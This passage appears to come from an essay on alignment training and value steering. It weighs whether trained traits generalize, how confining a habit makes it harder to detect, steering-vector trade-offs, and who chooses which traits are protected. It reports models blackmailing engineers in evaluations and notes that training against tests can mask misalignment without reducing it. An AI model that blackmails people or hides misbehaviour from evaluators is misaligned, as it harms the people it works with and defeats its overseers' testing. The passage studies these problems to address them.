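Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for a related method, training on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs before the usual post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model worse on tests similar to the documents, but the effect tended to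 disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents. Training on stories about admirable AIs and text about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training survived reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning in that experiment targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged similar behavior to the documents. The two studies also used different models, documents and tests. Anthropic has applied its methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, though production training changes many things at once.

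Selective attention may partly explain why these results seem to show that unwanted habits spread beyond their training context and wanted ones don't. Developers investigate when an unwanted habit spreads or a wanted one fails to, but they may never notice an unwanted habit that stays in its training context.

### Confined behaviour in ordinary tests

One argument against isolation is that an unwanted habit confined to a narrow context is harder to detect. Suppose a habit appears in 5% of a model's answers, whatever the subject. A tester who reads answers to 100 random prompts has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If the habit instead appears in 60% of answers, but only in a context that makes up one prompt in 1,000, that chance falls to about 6%, and the tester would need about 5,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

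The confined habit produces about 80 times fewer bad answers, so confinement reduces the total harm. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the context, because bad answers that appear only when a user describes symptoms could do more damage than a mild fault that appears everywhere.

Training against the test has a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the table, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. A developer who confines an edit on purpose at least knows which context to test, and should record it for whoever evaluates the model next.

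### The unity of the virtues

Philosophers have long argued about whether a person can have one good trait without the others. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras compares the virtues to the distinct parts of a face and says that a person can be brave and unjust. Socrates argues that the virtues are all a kind of knowledge of good and bad, so nobody can have just one. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepts that a person can have one natural tendency, such as boldness, without others. But he argues that full courage requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for, and that anyone with practical wisdom has the other virtues too.

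Cheerfulness and brevity are like Aristotle's natural tendencies, and his argument doesn't rule out changing them one at a time. Kindness is harder to isolate because acting kindly often means weighing comfort against truth. An edit that makes a model kinder but prevents any change in how it weighs the two may produce only a kinder tone. The results on ethical dilemmas loosely fit this view, since examples of good conduct helped much more when they included the reasons. However, the answers with reasons also came from better instructions, so they may have been better in other ways.

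Modern critics doubt that people's virtues are so unified. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used such evidence to argue that people mostly have local traits, such as honesty in exams. Neera Badhwar, in *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996), argues that virtues are unified within one area of life but not across all of them.

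The evidence on language models seems to fit this intermediate view best. Claude 4 behaved well in chat but much less well with tools. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with identical overall misalignment rates differed widely in deception or discrimination. So it is possible to isolate a trait, but isolating it does not make it desirable.

### Choosing which traits move together

A middle position is to list the traits that should move with the target, specify how far each should move, and protect only the rest. Weighted value steering can do this if the developer gives each trait that should move a weight above zero in Pan and colleagues' inverse-Gram correction.

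The geometry gives a reason to prefer this to complete isolation. Suppose the directions for warmth and encouragement have a cosine of 0.7, and the developer wants to move warmth by 1. The cost depends on how much encouragement may move:

| Requested movement in encouragement | Coefficients (warmth, encouragement) | Length of the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96, −1.37 | 1.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.48, −0.69 | 1.11 |
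| 0.7 | 1, 0 | 1.00 |

The top row is the full correction worked out earlier, and the bottom row is plain steering. Blocking half of the movement caused by the overlap makes the vector 11% longer, compared with 40% for blocking all of it. The added squared length grows with the square of the movement removed, so the last part of the isolation adds the most length.

The calculation covers only the activations at the steered layer. In generated text, the correction did worse than plain steering when Pan and colleagues requested two strongly overlapping values together. The correction also requires an exact number for each listed trait, so a developer can't specify that encouragement may rise by at most 0.7. Leaving encouragement off the list lets it change by any amount.

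Some combinations of values may be unreachable by any method. *VALUEFLOW* steered five values at once, each to a requested intensity. Requesting much more universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) and slightly more conformity could lower conformity. The two values probably conflict, because an answer that puts everyone's welfare first often has to question convention. Overlapping steering vectors are not the cause, since Pan and colleagues describe the method as working through text instructions.

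### Who writes the list

A user who sets the weights still depends on whoever chose the traits. In Pan and colleagues' system, a language model labelled climate questions for twelve candidate values taken from moral psychology. A statistical procedure then merged correlated values into four, partly for mathematical convenience, and these four captured 82.5% of the variance. Stakeholders can weight the four however they like, but they cannot ask for a value that was merged into another, and the correction does not protect it.

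*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives individuals a larger role by building a steering vector for each value in Schwartz's theory and adding the vectors for the values selected as targets. Schwartz's list is broader and has decades of research behind it, but it describes what people care about and omits behaviours such as refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty. Adding the chosen vectors does not by itself prevent other traits or values from changing.

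Developers could sensibly set the traits that users may not change, including honesty and refusal, and leave the rest to users. Anthropic does part of this in its constitution, which states publicly what Claude's character should be so that outsiders can dispute it. Outsiders have no such chance when the list of protected traits is inside a training script.

The choice of technique also determines what happens to traits that nobody listed. The inverse-Gram correction lets them change freely, while a KL penalty preserves whichever ones appear in the protected text, good or bad. Preserving everything is the safer default for a model with sound safety behaviour, but for a model that blackmails engineers in a fifth of tests, it would preserve the blackmail too.
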